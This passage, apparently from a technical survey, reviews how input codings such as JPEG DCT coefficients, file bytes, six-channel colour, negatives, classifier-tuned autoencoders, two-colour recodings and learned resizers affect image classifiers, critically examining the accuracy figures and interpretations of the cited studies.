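Colour conversions keep the pixel grid, but the DCT changes its shape. In a typical JPEG file, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels is stored as 28 × 28 blocks for brightness and 14 × 14 for each of the two colour components, with 64 coefficients per block. Dos Santos, Sebe and Almeida (2020), in *How Far Can We Get with Neural Networks Straight from JPEG?*, point out that the DCT is a convolution with 64 fixed filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move eight pixels at a time. A network that takes DCT coefficients as input is therefore much like a pixel network with a frozen first layer. The patches in this layer never overlap, unlike those in the first layer of most convolutional networks.

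The usual architectures do not suit DCT coefficients as input. Qi, Chamain and Ding (2023), in *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification*, note that ResNets developed for decoded pictures tend to lose accuracy on them. To suit the coefficients, Gueguen, Sergeev and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Neural Networks Straight from JPEG*, rebuilt the early part of ResNet-50. They left out its first stage, which shrinks the image from 224 positions a side to 56, because the DCT grid has only 28. They also made the filters in the next stages move in smaller steps, because otherwise each value in those layers would have depended on too large an area of the picture too early. Qi, Chamain and Ding also found that JPEG's colour conversion hardly changed when they let training adjust it.

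The colour components, at half the resolution, needed separate treatment. One version of the network enlarges them by a fixed rule, another enlarges them with a trainable layer, and a third processes brightness and colour separately and joins them later. Two other teams have since retrained some of these networks, Deguerre, Chatelain and Gasso (2020), in *Object Detection in the DCT Domain*, and dos Santos and colleagues, who had no access to the original program and rebuilt it from the published description. Their top-1 accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, are as follows:

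| Input to ResNet-50 | Gueguen and colleagues | Deguerre and colleagues | Dos Santos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 75.78 | 74.73 | 73.46 |
| DCT, colour enlarged by a fixed rule | 75.94 | – | 72.33 |
| DCT, colour enlarged by a trainable layer | 76.06 | 74.55 | – |
| DCT, colour joined later | 75.92 | 74.82 | – |

Gueguen and colleagues found that DCT networks were up to 0.28 points more accurate than an RGB network. When Deguerre and colleagues retrained them, one DCT network scored 0.09 points above RGB and another 0.18 below. Dos Santos and colleagues found a loss of 1.13 points. The accuracy of the RGB network, nominally the same in all three studies, varied by 2.3 points between teams. Small differences in procedure can thus change accuracy by several times the gain that Gueguen and colleagues found.

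The DCT versions in the table also needed 32 to 40 percent more arithmetic than the RGB version and had 7 to 11 percent more parameters, according to dos Santos and colleagues. If they had been clearly more accurate, the extra capacity could have been the reason. The results do support the conclusion that a suitably altered ResNet-50 can learn about as well from coefficients as from pixels when it has all of ImageNet to train on. The practical attraction was speed, since the computer can skip part of the decoding. Gueguen and colleagues report a variant that ran 1.77 times as fast as ResNet-50 with about the same accuracy. Deguerre and colleagues got a speed-up of only 1.2 times from a comparable network on a different graphics processor.

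The DCT does much worse when the network is adapted less carefully. Deguerre and colleagues also adapted VGG, an older convolutional network, by removing its first three groups of layers. Its accuracy fell from 71.9 percent on RGB to 65.5 percent on DCT coefficients. This drop can't be attributed to the coding alone, because the DCT network had also lost a good part of its depth.

The amount of data seems to matter too. On a subset of ImageNet with 211 categories and about 215,000 training images, dos Santos and colleagues measured 76.28 percent for RGB and 70.28 percent for the DCT, a gap of six points, compared with about one on the full set. An inductive bias in favour of pixels would produce this pattern, because a bias matters less as examples accumulate, but a subset with fewer categories is also a different task. When they merged the categories into 12 groups and shrank the images,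 the gap grew from 2.3 points at the full size to 9.1 points at the smallest, where the network received a crop only 28 pixels wide, or three and a half DCT blocks.

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Frequency Domain*, kept the rest of the network closer to the original and reduced the input instead. Their ResNet-50 received 192 channels, one for each of 64 frequencies in each of three colour components, and a small gate learned which channels to switch off. It mostly kept low frequencies. They also gave MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, a fixed selection of 12 channels, and its top-1 accuracy was 0.454 points higher than the RGB version's. With six channels and half as many input numbers, it was 0.074 points higher.

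But this comparison changed the size of the source picture as well as the coding. The 12-channel input contains as many numbers as the RGB input, 150,528 for the usual 224-pixel picture. Divided among 12 channels, these numbers form a grid of 112 × 112 blocks, which comes from a picture 896 pixels wide. Dos Santos and colleagues say the method is meant to avoid losing useful detail when a program shrinks pictures to the usual size. The gain may therefore come from a better way of shrinking large photographs rather than from a preference for frequency coefficients.

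These networks keep most of their accuracy with brightness alone. When Deguerre and colleagues left out Cb and Cr, accuracy fell from 74.82 to 73.25 percent for ResNet-50 and from 65.5 to 62.6 percent for VGG. Both losses are smaller than the five points or more that CaffeNet lost with greyscale images, and the stronger network lost less. Among the networks for faces, the deeper ones also lost less. Deeper networks may make up for missing colour by using shape and texture better, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

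### Patches and file bytes

A vision transformer needs fewer changes than a ResNet to accept JPEG coefficients, because the fully connected layer that receives each patch does not depend on which numbers are neighbours. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 RGB values. In a JPEG file with colour at half resolution, the same patch consists of four brightness blocks and one block for each colour component, or 384 coefficients. The layer needs a narrower input, but little else has to change. The DCT also only rotates the brightness values within the patch, and by the symmetry argument this rotation need not affect such a layer, at least under plain gradient descent.

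Park and Johnson (2022), in *RGB no more*, tested this on a small transformer, ViT-Ti. They trained it on JPEG coefficients and found no loss of accuracy compared with the RGB version, while training was up to 39.2 percent faster and classification up to 17.9 percent faster. They also had to rework data augmentation, the random changes that add variety to training images, to operate directly on coefficients, so the two training runs differed in augmentation as well as coding. Still, the network itself changed very little, so the equal accuracy is better evidence that the coding makes no difference than the results for ResNet-50, where the network and the coding changed together.

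Horton and colleagues (2023), in *Bytes Are All You Need*, removed the decoding step completely. Their transformer, ByteFormer, receives the bytes of an image or audio file in order. The main difficulty is the length of the input. An uncompressed TIFF file of a 224 × 224 picture takes up 150,668 bytes, one for each RGB value and 140 more, whereas an ordinary vision transformer would cut the same picture into a few hundred patches.

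Horton and colleagues point out that ByteFormer's accuracy depends on the file format. This is because a byte's meaning is fixed in some formats but not in others. In an uncompressed TIFF file, the bytes are the RGB values themselves, so the network receives an ordinary coding with the rows laid end to end. The bytes of a JPEG file have no fixed meaning because the last step of compression gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. A coefficient can therefore begin in the middle of one byte and end in the middle of the next, and a change to one coefficient may shift everything after it. A short program can undo this step, but a network that has to learn the rule from labelled pictures has a harder task than one that receives the unpacked coefficients.

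### Six channels per pixel

The experiments so far judged codings by accuracy and speed. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, chose a coding for its effect on explanations, meaning pictures of what led a network to its answer. With colour values between 0 and 1, they write each pixel as

[r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b]

The last three numbers follow from the first three, so the coding contains no extra information. Its purpose depends on how the network works. Where an ordinary unit outputs a weighted sum, a B-cos unit outputs

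ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here x is the input, ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between them. The output reaches its maximum, the length of x, only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. With B = 1, the output is a weighted sum of the input. With B = 2, weights at an angle of 60 degrees to the input produce a quarter of the maximum, rather than the half they produce with B = 1. Training favors large outputs for the correct label, so it pushes the weights to line up with the patterns that identify each category.

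For any one image, the cosines are fixed numbers, and the whole network reduces to a single matrix W(x) with

output = W(x) x

The row of this matrix for the label "cat" contains one weight for every number in the image. A pixel's contribution to the cat score is the sum of its values, each multiplied by its weight. In plain RGB, black is [0, 0, 0], so a black pixel contributes nothing, whatever its weights are, and the fur of a black cat could never count directly towards "cat". Ordinary networks avoid this by subtracting the average colour first, which turns black into negative numbers, and by adding constants inside the layers. The original B-cos networks do neither, because the explanation would omit the part of the output that comes from the added constants.

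In the six-channel coding, the numbers for every pixel add up to 3. Black becomes [0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1] and can contribute as much as white. Mid-tones remain at a slight disadvantage because the maximum output of a unit depends on the length of its input, which is 1.73 for black and white pixels and 1.22 for a mid-grey pixel.

The coding also lets the weights be shown in colour. Training aligns the direction of the weights with the image but doesn't constrain their size. In RGB, direction alone can't identify a colour, because [0.001, 0, 0] is practically black but points in the same direction as pure red, [1, 0, 0]. With six channels, the ratio within each pair fixes the colour. If the weights for r and 1−r at some pixel are 0.02 and 0.11, dividing the first by their sum gives 0.154, which is a red code of 39, as in the brown pixel. Böhle and colleagues decode every pixel this way, leave out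 those with a negative total contribution, and make pixels with small weights more transparent. The results look like coloured cut-outs of the object, sometimes with parts of the background that tend to accompany it.

B-cos networks were about as accurate as standard ones on ImageNet. A B-cos DenseNet-121 scored 73.3 percent, or 74.4 percent with longer training, against 74.4 percent for the standard version. A B-cos ResNet-34 scored 71.7 percent, against 73.3 percent for the standard version. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended the method to newer architectures and exceeded 80 percent. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the coding on accuracy, because B-cos networks also use different arithmetic in every layer.

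It would be easy to take the clear pictures for a view of the coding that networks prefer. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, provide a good reason not to. They convert an ordinary, already trained RGB network to six channels by halving each first-layer weight w and giving the matching extra channel −w/2. After the average colour has been subtracted, the extra channel is the exact negative of the original, −s in place of s, so the two contributions add up to

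(w/2) s + (−w/2)(−s) = ws

The converted network gives the same answers as before, and its weights can now be shown in colour, but the pictures are hard to interpret. They become readable only after Arya and colleagues raise B to 2, remove the added constants and train the network further. A single pass through the training images already makes a large difference. The six channels allow the colour display, and the pressure on the weights to line up with the image makes the display look like the object.

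### Photographic negatives

A photographic negative replaces each colour value r with 1−r. In the six-channel coding, this swaps the first three numbers with the last three. Like swapping red and blue, this only reorders the input channels, so a network with independent random starting weights should learn equally well either way.

The conclusion also holds for ordinary RGB. If the program subtracts the average colour of the training set, every value in a negative is the original value with its sign reversed. By the symmetry argument, this makes no difference to a fully connected network. The same argument applies to a convolutional network because the sign is reversed at every position, so a filter with all its weights reversed produces the same output from the negative as the original filter does from the photograph. A network trained and tested on negatives should therefore match one trained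 and tested on normal photographs, apart from chance differences.

In 2017, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues trained convolutional networks on normal images and found that they were significantly less accurate on negatives. The symmetry argument rules out any built-in advantage for positives, so the drop must come from what the networks had learned from their training images. By contrast, networks trained from the start on flipped CIFAR-10 images still did worse, which points to a preference in the architecture and training method.

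People have a related difficulty with negatives. They can name most objects in a negative easily enough, but they have trouble recognising faces, even those of friends or celebrities. This may be because hardly anyone has much practice with negative faces, or because human vision relies on the normal direction of light and shade to work out the shape of a face. With a network, an experimenter can separate these two kinds of explanation by training a new copy on negatives alone. Nobody can raise a person that way, so a human failure on negatives does not by itself show which explanation is right.

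## Recoding images to suit a classifier that is already trained

A network that trains on photographic negatives can adapt its weights to them. A frozen classifier cannot, so the adjustment has to happen in the images. An experimenter can search for the recoding that one particular network labels most accurately, using gradient descent on the parameters of the recoding:

choose φ to minimise the average of L(f(g(x; φ)), y)

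Here x is an image, y is its correct label, g is the recoding with adjustable parameters φ, f is the frozen classifier and L measures its error. Learned resizers use the same formula but train f along with g.

### Tuning an autoencoder with a classifier's gradients

In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) recoded images with an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into fewer numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Their autoencoder, called SegNet, consists of two copies of the convolutional part of VGG-16, the second in reverse order. For an image 224 pixels square, the encoder turns 150,528 numbers into 25,088. It also passes on the positions of the maxima in each pooling layer, which help the decoder put edges back in the right places.

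In the first stage of training, the two halves learned to reproduce photographs from a public collection of Flickr images, without labels or a classifier. Palacio and colleagues removed placeholders and other non-photographs, then trained on the remaining 92.1 million images once. The first author's doctoral thesis, Palacio Bustamante (2023), *Towards Interpretable Models for Computer Vision*, gives the average squared error on ImageNet's test images as 0.0008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical error is the square root of that, 0.028, or about 7 codes out of 255. The thesis equates 0.0008 with an error of one code in every fifth value, but it does so without taking the square root.

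In the second stage, Palacio and colleagues froze the encoder, put a frozen classifier behind the decoder, and trained the decoder alone on ImageNet's labelled training images. They had also tried adjusting the encoder, but got the best results this way. If x′ is the rebuilt image, the gradient for the decoder's parameters is

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂φ

The first factor gives the change in the classifier's error for a slight rise in each colour value of each pixel, taken separately. The second gives the effect of each decoder parameter on those values. The decoder starts from weights that produce a good likeness of the photograph, but nothing in this stage rewards likeness, so its output can depart from the photograph.

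The experiment used five classifiers, each with its own copy of the decoder. Four were well-known ImageNet networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. The fifth was LeNet-5, which Palacio and colleagues enlarged to accept 224-pixel images and included as a weak comparison. These are the top-1 accuracies on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, in percent:

| Classifier | Original images | Autoencoder before tuning | Autoencoder after tuning | Change from original |
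|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 32.30 | 31.08 | 34.85 | +2.55 |
| AlexNet | 54.96 | 51.89 | 56.13 | +1.17 |
| VGG-16 | 71.35 | 67.59 | 71.65 | +0.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.02 | 71.19 | 74.94 | +0.92 |
| Inception v3 | 77.12 | 74.42 | 76.71 | −0.41 |

The untuned autoencoder lowered every classifier's accuracy by one to four percentage points, although its pictures look nearly identical to the originals. After tuning, four classifiers scored higher than they had originally. Inception v3 recovered 2.29 of the 2.70 points it had lost, and so classified about 200 fewer images correctly than it originally had. VGG-16's gain is smaller than that difference, at 150 images. Each tuned result comes from a single run.

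The gains do not show that the classifiers had been receiving an unsuitable coding, because the decoder can do part of the classifying itself. It has millions of parameters, which were trained on labelled images in the second stage. LeNet-5 gained the most, which fits this explanation, since a weaker classifier leaves more for extra layers to improve.

Palacio and colleagues also added random noise to the photographs. The untuned autoencoder lowered the classifiers' accuracy on these noisy images, but the tuned ones raised it. At moderate noise, AlexNet's accuracy fell below LeNet-5's without an autoencoder but stayed above it with AlexNet's tuned autoencoder. The tuned decoders therefore reduce noise in the photograph itself as well as repairing the autoencoder's own errors.

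### What the tuned images look like

The tuned images still show the original scene, but their overall look differs by classifier. Palacio and colleagues compared the versions by eye and with histograms of the three CIELAB values, which separate lightness from colour.

| Classifier | Visible change | Change in the CIELAB histograms |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pink hue, checkerboard pattern | Peaks in a\* and b\* |
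| VGG-16 | Smallest change of the four | Close to the original |
| ResNet-50 | Checkerboard pattern, dark areas lighter and bright areas darker | Peaks in a\* and b\*, narrower range of L\* |
| Inception v3 | Yellow-brown tint, dark areas lighter and bright areas darker | Strong shift in b\* away from blue, narrower range of L\* |

These changes cover the whole picture and look much the same from one photograph to the next. Palacio Bustamante considered whether tuning preserved the object better than the background, or the centre better than the edges, and concluded from the uniform patterns that it did neither. The decoder's design weakens that conclusion, because its convolution layers apply the same weights at every position, which makes a uniform change much easier to learn than one that follows an object's outline.

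A tint that is the same in every picture carries no information about whether a picture shows a dog or a truck. It may move the colour values into a range where AlexNet's fixed weights work slightly better, or it may make no difference, in which case training would not remove it. Subtracting the tint and measuring accuracy again would show which is true. Until someone does this, the pink pictures are weak evidence of what AlexNet responds to.

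### Exchanging images between classifiers

Palacio and colleagues then gave each classifier the images tuned for the others. Each row of this table is one set of images, each column is the classifier that labelled them, and each entry is the top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Images tuned for | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 34.84 | 30.77 | 4.16 | 47.30 | 43.52 |
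| AlexNet | 2.11 | 56.13 | 0.97 | 9.25 | 53.75 |
| VGG-16 | 29.29 | 53.62 | 71.63 | 73.00 | 74.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.63 | 49.72 | 7.10 | 74.94 | 72.49 |
| Inception v3 | 18.29 | 30.24 | 45.55 | 45.40 | 76.71 |

Every classifier did best on the images tuned for it. ResNet-50 reached 73.00 percent accuracy on the images tuned for VGG-16, but VGG-16 reached only 7.10 percent on those tuned for ResNet-50. Inception v3 did well on the images tuned for AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but no other classifier did well on the images tuned for Inception v3.

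Images from the autoencoder tuned with VGG-16's gradients also raised the accuracy of AlexNet and ResNet-50 by almost two points over the untuned autoencoder. The tuning must have restored some detail that other networks use too.

To compare pairs of classifiers that differ in strength, Palacio and colleagues divide by the accuracy of the weaker one:

score = (accuracy of classifier B on A's images) / (the lower of A's and B's accuracies on their own images)

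The score is 0.10 (7.10 / 71.63) for VGG-16 on ResNet-50's images and 1.02 (73.00 / 71.63) for ResNet-50 on VGG-16's images. Palacio and colleagues take a score near 1 as a sign that B uses at least the part of the image the weaker network uses.

Palacio and colleagues then set a threshold and list, for each set of images, the classifiers that score above it. At a threshold of 0.2, AlexNet's images suit only AlexNet and Inception v3. ResNet-50's images suit those two and ResNet-50. LeNet-5's images suit all but VGG-16, and the images of VGG-16 and Inception v3 suit all five. Each list contains the one before it, so the sets of images form a single order. At 0.8 the lists are again nested, but Inception v3's images drop from the top to the bottom because they suit only Inception v3. They read the order as a ranking of how much of the input each network uses, and conclude that ResNet-50 can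 use "as little or less than 10%" of it.

### Why the score is not a share of the image

The ten percent comes from VGG-16's accuracy on ResNet-50's images. It is a ratio of two accuracies, neither of which measures how much of an image ResNet-50 uses. The score can also exceed 1, so it cannot be a share of the image. Its highest value, 1.36, is for ResNet-50 on LeNet-5's images, where ResNet-50's accuracy was 28 points lower than on its own images. The score is high only because the formula divides by LeNet-5's low accuracy.

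Inception v3 labelled 72.49 percent of the images recoded for ResNet-50 correctly, so the images must contain enough information to classify that many, even though VGG-16 failed on them. VGG-16 failed because its fixed weights could not use the information in this form, just as a frozen classifier can fail on images with swapped colour channels. Training a new VGG-16 on the recoded images would be a fairer test of what they contain.

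The thesis argues more carefully that if a classifier keeps its accuracy on images that contain less information, the information that remains is an upper limit on what the classifier needs. This reasoning is sound, but applying it requires a valid measure of the remaining information.

The thesis also tries to rank the networks by *effective capacity*, or how much they can represent after training. It places VGG-16 below ResNet-50 and Inception v3, partly because both did better than VGG-16 on images recoded to suit VGG-16. But both also beat VGG-16 on ordinary photographs, so this result adds little support for the ranking.

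### Mutual information

For their measure of remaining information, Palacio and colleagues used *mutual information*. In this setting, it states how much the value of a pixel in one image reveals about the value at the same position in another:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

P(x, y) is the share of positions where the first image has value x and the second has value y, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares for each image alone. The result is high if each x always goes with the same y, and close to zero if the two images are unrelated. Palacio and colleagues scaled the result to a fixed range and used it to compare each of the 50,000 test images with its rebuilt version.

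The untuned autoencoder preserved the most of the original images. The tuned ones followed in the order VGG-16, Inception v3, LeNet-5, ResNet-50, AlexNet. This matches the nested order at the threshold of 0.2, which Palacio and colleagues take as confirmation, but it doesn't match the order of the classifiers by accuracy or size. Inception v3's images also rank second among the tuned autoencoders here but last at the threshold of 0.8. Other networks did badly on them even though they preserved much of the original.

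The measure also penalises reversible changes. Suppose a decoder adds 10 to the pixel values on the white squares of a checkerboard and subtracts 10 on the black squares. A rebuilt value of 100 could then correspond to an original value of 90 or 110, so the mutual information between the original and rebuilt values falls. Yet anyone who knows the pattern can subtract it and recover the picture exactly, provided that no value has gone past the end of the scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50, the two networks whose images have strong checkerboards, come last in the ranking.

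A second comparison confirms that these checkerboards hardly vary from one image to the next. Palacio and colleagues took 25,000 random pairs of different photographs and measured the mutual information between their rebuilt versions. Unrelated photographs should have little in common, but the values for AlexNet and ResNet-50 were comparatively high because the same pattern lay over both pictures. The pattern therefore explains at least part of these two networks' low ranking, and it is unclear how much of the photograph their decoders discarded.

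### Where the checkerboards may come from

Palacio Bustamante interprets the checkerboards as marking positions that carry no information for the classifier. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the training method. If the classifier did not respond to a pixel, the gradient there would be zero, and tuning would change the pixel only as a side effect of changes elsewhere. This objection agrees with a later chapter of the thesis, which associates the largest changes with large gradients.

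Another explanation is the layout of the classifiers. ResNet-50's first layer has filters 7 pixels wide that move two pixels at a time, so each pixel falls under 9, 12 or 16 filter positions, depending on its location. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, which also gives uneven coverage. VGG-16's first filters move one pixel at a time, so every pixel away from the border falls under nine positions. Uneven coverage creates a regular grid pattern in the gradient, which tuning can transfer to the images. This explanation fits VGG-16's small changes, but it does not fit Inception v3 well, because that network's first filters also move two pixels at a time, yet the checkerboards in its images are faint.

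The decoder probably contributes as well. To enlarge a map, it puts each value into one of four cells, leaves the other three at zero, and smooths the result with further convolutions. Small changes in the weights of those convolutions can leave a visible grid. The decoder's design cannot be the only cause, because it was the same for all five classifiers. But it may have favoured VGG-16, since both halves of the autoencoder are copies of that network. Repeating the experiment with a differently designed autoencoder would show which patterns come from the classifiers.

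### The same autoencoders as a defence

In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) reused their group's tuned autoencoders to defend against *adversarial perturbations*, small changes to an image chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They assumed that a tuned autoencoder passes on only the part of an image that the classifier uses. An attacker usually finds a perturbation by following the classifier's gradient back to the pixels. With the autoencoder in front, the gradient also passes through an encoder trained without labels. Folz and colleagues expected this gradient to point mainly to places that are hard to rebuild, such as sharp edges, and less to places that decide the label.

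They checked this by mapping the gradients, which show how strongly each pixel affects the error, and comparing the maps with a structural similarity index, on which identical maps score 1. The map for ResNet-50 alone scored 0.17 against the map for ResNet-50 behind its tuned autoencoder, and 0.18 against the map for ResNet-50 behind the untuned one. The gradients changed a great deal, but nearly all of the change came from adding an autoencoder rather than from tuning it.

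A second check gave a similar result. Folz and colleagues computed each map once for the correct label and once for a random wrong one. The similarity between the two maps was 0.34 for ResNet-50 alone, 0.47 with the untuned autoencoder in front of it, and 0.50 with the tuned one. The label affected the map less with an autoencoder in front, and tuning added little.

Folz and colleagues report that the defence held up about as well against attackers who knew of it as other leading defences did against attackers who did not know of them. But success as a defence would not show that the tuned images contain only what the classifier uses, because an autoencoder can also weaken an attack by disturbing the attacker's gradients. According to the thesis, attackers have repeatedly found ways around defences of that kind.

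### Two colours

An autoencoder can change an image in almost any way, so a recoding with tighter limits is easier to interpret. *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors* (Hou, Zheng and Gould, 2020) introduces ColorCNN, a recoding whose output may contain only a fixed number of colours, as few as two. In the two-colour case, a small network assigns each pixel to one of two groups. The program then paints each group in the average colour of its pixels in the original photograph, so ColorCNN affects the colours only through its grouping.

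A hard choice between two groups has no useful gradient, so during training Hou and colleagues let each pixel be a blend of the colours, weighted by the network's confidence in each group. The blended images contain more than two colours and are easier for the classifier to label than the final ones, so Hou and colleagues added random noise to them to make the task harder.

Hou and colleagues compared ColorCNN with standard methods for reducing colours, such as MedianCut, which repeatedly splits an image's colours into groups at the median value. These standard methods are designed to keep the picture close to the original, without regard to any classifier. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for a frozen AlexNet trained on full-colour images. The figures for standard methods are calculated from the paper's reported gains in percentage points. They are approximate because the relative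 gains in the paper do not agree with the percentage-point gains.

| Image set | Categories | Full colour | Two colours, standard methods | Two colours, ColorCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.8 | 44.5 | 82.1 |
| STL10 | 10 | 73.8 | 42.7 | 52.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 50.2 | 11.5 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 62.5 | 16.2 | 24.8 |

In the most favourable case, AlexNet kept 95 percent of its full-colour accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two colours. On CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size, it kept only 40 percent. Two colours may be enough to distinguish CIFAR-10's ten categories, such as ships and cats, but not CIFAR-100's hundred.

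AlexNet's accuracy with the standard methods may be low only because it had never trained on two-colour images. This difference between training and test images lowered the accuracy of stronger classifiers even more. In *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors and Beyond* (Hou, Zheng and Gould, 2022), AlexNet correctly labelled 11.3 percent of the Tiny ImageNet pictures that MedianCut had reduced to two colours, compared with 10.2 percent for VGG-16 and 6.2 percent for ResNet-18. On full-colour images, ResNet-18 is the most accurate of the three and AlexNet the least.

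The 2022 paper introduces a revised method, ColorCNN+, with an added training term that rewards grouping pixels as MedianCut does. The strength of this term sets the balance between fidelity to the original colours and accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a frozen ResNet-18 scored 76.4 percent in full colour and the following with fewer colours:

| Colours | MedianCut | ColorCNN | ColorCNN+, no fidelity term | ColorCNN+, strong fidelity term |
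|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 23.7 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 33.1 | 45.7 | 30.6 |
| 8 | 44.0 | 41.7 | 52.8 | 44.9 |
| 16 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 57.1 | 59.3 |
| 32 | 66.2 | 49.3 | 60.1 | 66.3 |
| 64 | 70.8 | 51.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |

The method that ignores fidelity more than doubled MedianCut's accuracy with two colours but fell ten points behind it with 64. An image recoded to suit a classifier can therefore be classified less accurately than one that simply stays close to the photograph. Hou and colleagues attribute this, for ColorCNN, to overfitting, in which the method learns to lower the classifier's error on the blended images used in training without always lowering it on the final images, where each pixel takes a single colour. With two colours, the advantage over MedianCut was larger on photographs in artistic styles, where accuracy was 66.4 percent for ColorCNN+, 36.4 for MedianCut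 and 72.0 in full colour.

Many of the two-colour pictures are easy for a person to recognise. They keep the outline of a boat, the wheels of a car or the stripes of a tabby cat. Versions tuned for AlexNet mostly keep outlines, while those for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 also keep finer texture, such as the markings on a bird's breast. Hou and colleagues infer that weaker classifiers make less use of fine detail, though they base this on a handful of pictures. They also tried dithering, which scatters dots of the available colours to imitate the missing shades. Dithering makes pictures look better to people, but it lowered the networks' accuracy.

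ColorCNN may do more than uncover structure that was already in the photograph. Because it trains on labels, it could learn to recognise the object and arrange some pixels as a signal for the classifier. There is ample room for such a signal, since a two-colour image of 32 × 32 pixels holds 1,024 bits and naming one of ten categories takes fewer than four. The familiar outlines in the images suggest that this is not the main effect. Testing the images on other classifiers, as Palacio and colleagues did with theirs, would show how much they depend on the classifier used in training.

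### Patterns that raise a classifier's confidence

How strong such a signal can be is clear from experiments that add one on purpose. An adversarial perturbation δ increases a classifier's error. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, reversed the aim:

choose δ to minimise L(f(x + δ), y)

They point out that this would be pointless if they could change every pixel, since they could simply write the label into the image. They therefore changed only a small square patch, like a sticker on an object, with one patch for each category. Each patch starts as random noise. The program pastes it at a random position, size and angle onto training images of its category, calculates the gradient of the frozen classifier's error, and adjusts the patch's pixels to reduce the error.

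Salman and colleagues raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 26.3 points by adding a patch that covered 5 percent of each picture. They then damaged the patched pictures in 15 ways, including blur, noise and compression. Patches of the same size raised accuracy on the damaged pictures by 31.7 points on average, although neither the patches nor the classifier had been trained on such damage.

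The experimenter chooses each patch by the correct label, so the patch itself supplies the answer, and these gains do not mean that the classifier became better at recognising the object. Salman and colleagues also tried other forms of signal. One was the training photograph that the classifier labelled with the least error in each category, shrunk to the size of a sticker. The others were QR codes with a standard reader, and fixed patches of random noise with a classifier trained to recognise them. On damaged images, the optimised patches did better than the QR codes and the fixed noise. A frozen network can therefore respond more reliably to a pattern shaped by its own gradients than a purpose-built reader does to a QR code.

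The patterns also work outside the computer. Salman and colleagues printed four patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to objects, and photographed each object from 18 positions with and without its patch. A ResNet-18 gave these results:

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
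| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

Over all 72 positions, correct answers rose from 27 to 48. The sample is small, and the only comparison is between a patch and no patch. Salman and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 to design surface patterns for computer models of a jet, a minibus, a container ship and a truck. A ResNet-18 then recognised the patterned versions more often than the ordinary ones in a simulated city, even in snow and fog. Patterns fitted to one network can thus help another, at least when the two have similar designs.

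The tuned images of Palacio and colleagues may contain added hints for the classifier as well as preserved detail. Their decoder could alter every pixel, and its training rewarded any change that reduced the classifier's error. Unlike the patches, the decoder received no label with a new photograph, so it could add a pattern typical of dogs only after detecting signs of a dog in the encoder's output. A decoder of that size, trained on more than a million labelled images, could plausibly learn to do so. Looking at the images is not enough to tell added hints from preserved detail. Model metamers present a related difficulty, since they can give nearly the same activations as a photograph but look nothing like it.

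## Front ends trained together with the classifier

The recodings so far had to suit a classifier that could not change. In *joint training*, the experimenter puts a *front end*, a small trainable module that transforms the image, before the classifier, and gradient descent adjusts both:

choose φ and θ to minimise the average of L(f(g(x; φ); θ), y)

Here g is the front end, and the classifier's parameters θ can now change as well. Learned camera pipelines use the same arrangement but start from raw sensor readings.

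The training error depends only on the combined effect of the front end and the classifier, so it does not fully determine the image passed between them. If the front end doubles the distance of every colour value from mid-grey, the classifier can halve its first-layer weights, adjust its biases and give the same scores. It can undo a tint in much the same way. Many pairs of front end and classifier are therefore equally accurate, and the starting weights influence which pair training reaches. The decoders of Palacio and colleagues had to produce images that a classifier with fixed weights could use, whereas in joint training the classifier also adapts to the images.

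### A learned resizer

Most classifiers take images of a fixed size, so a program first has to shrink each photograph. The usual method, bilinear resizing, makes each new pixel a weighted average of nearby old ones. *Learning to Resize Images for Computer Vision Tasks* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2021) replaced this method with a small convolutional network.

The resizer has two paths. One shrinks the photograph bilinearly. The other applies filters 7 pixels wide to the photograph, shrinks the resulting maps bilinearly, and uses further convolution layers to reduce them to three colour channels. The output is the sum of the two paths, so the convolution layers only have to learn a correction to the ordinary resized picture. The default version has about 11,900 parameters, compared with about 23 million in ResNet-50.

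The loss contains only the classification error, with no term for similarity to the photograph, because Talebi and Milanfar see no need for the intermediate image to look good to a person. They trained a separate resizer with each of four ImageNet classifiers. The resizers started from random weights and the classifiers from weights already trained on bilinearly resized images. The table gives top-1 error in percent. The classifier receives 224-pixel images in every column except the last.

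| Classifier | Bilinear | Learned resizer, best input size | Learned resizer, 224-pixel input | Bilinear, best larger image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v2 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 24.1 | 27.3 (256 pixels) |
| DenseNet-121 | 33.1 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 29.7 (368 pixels) |
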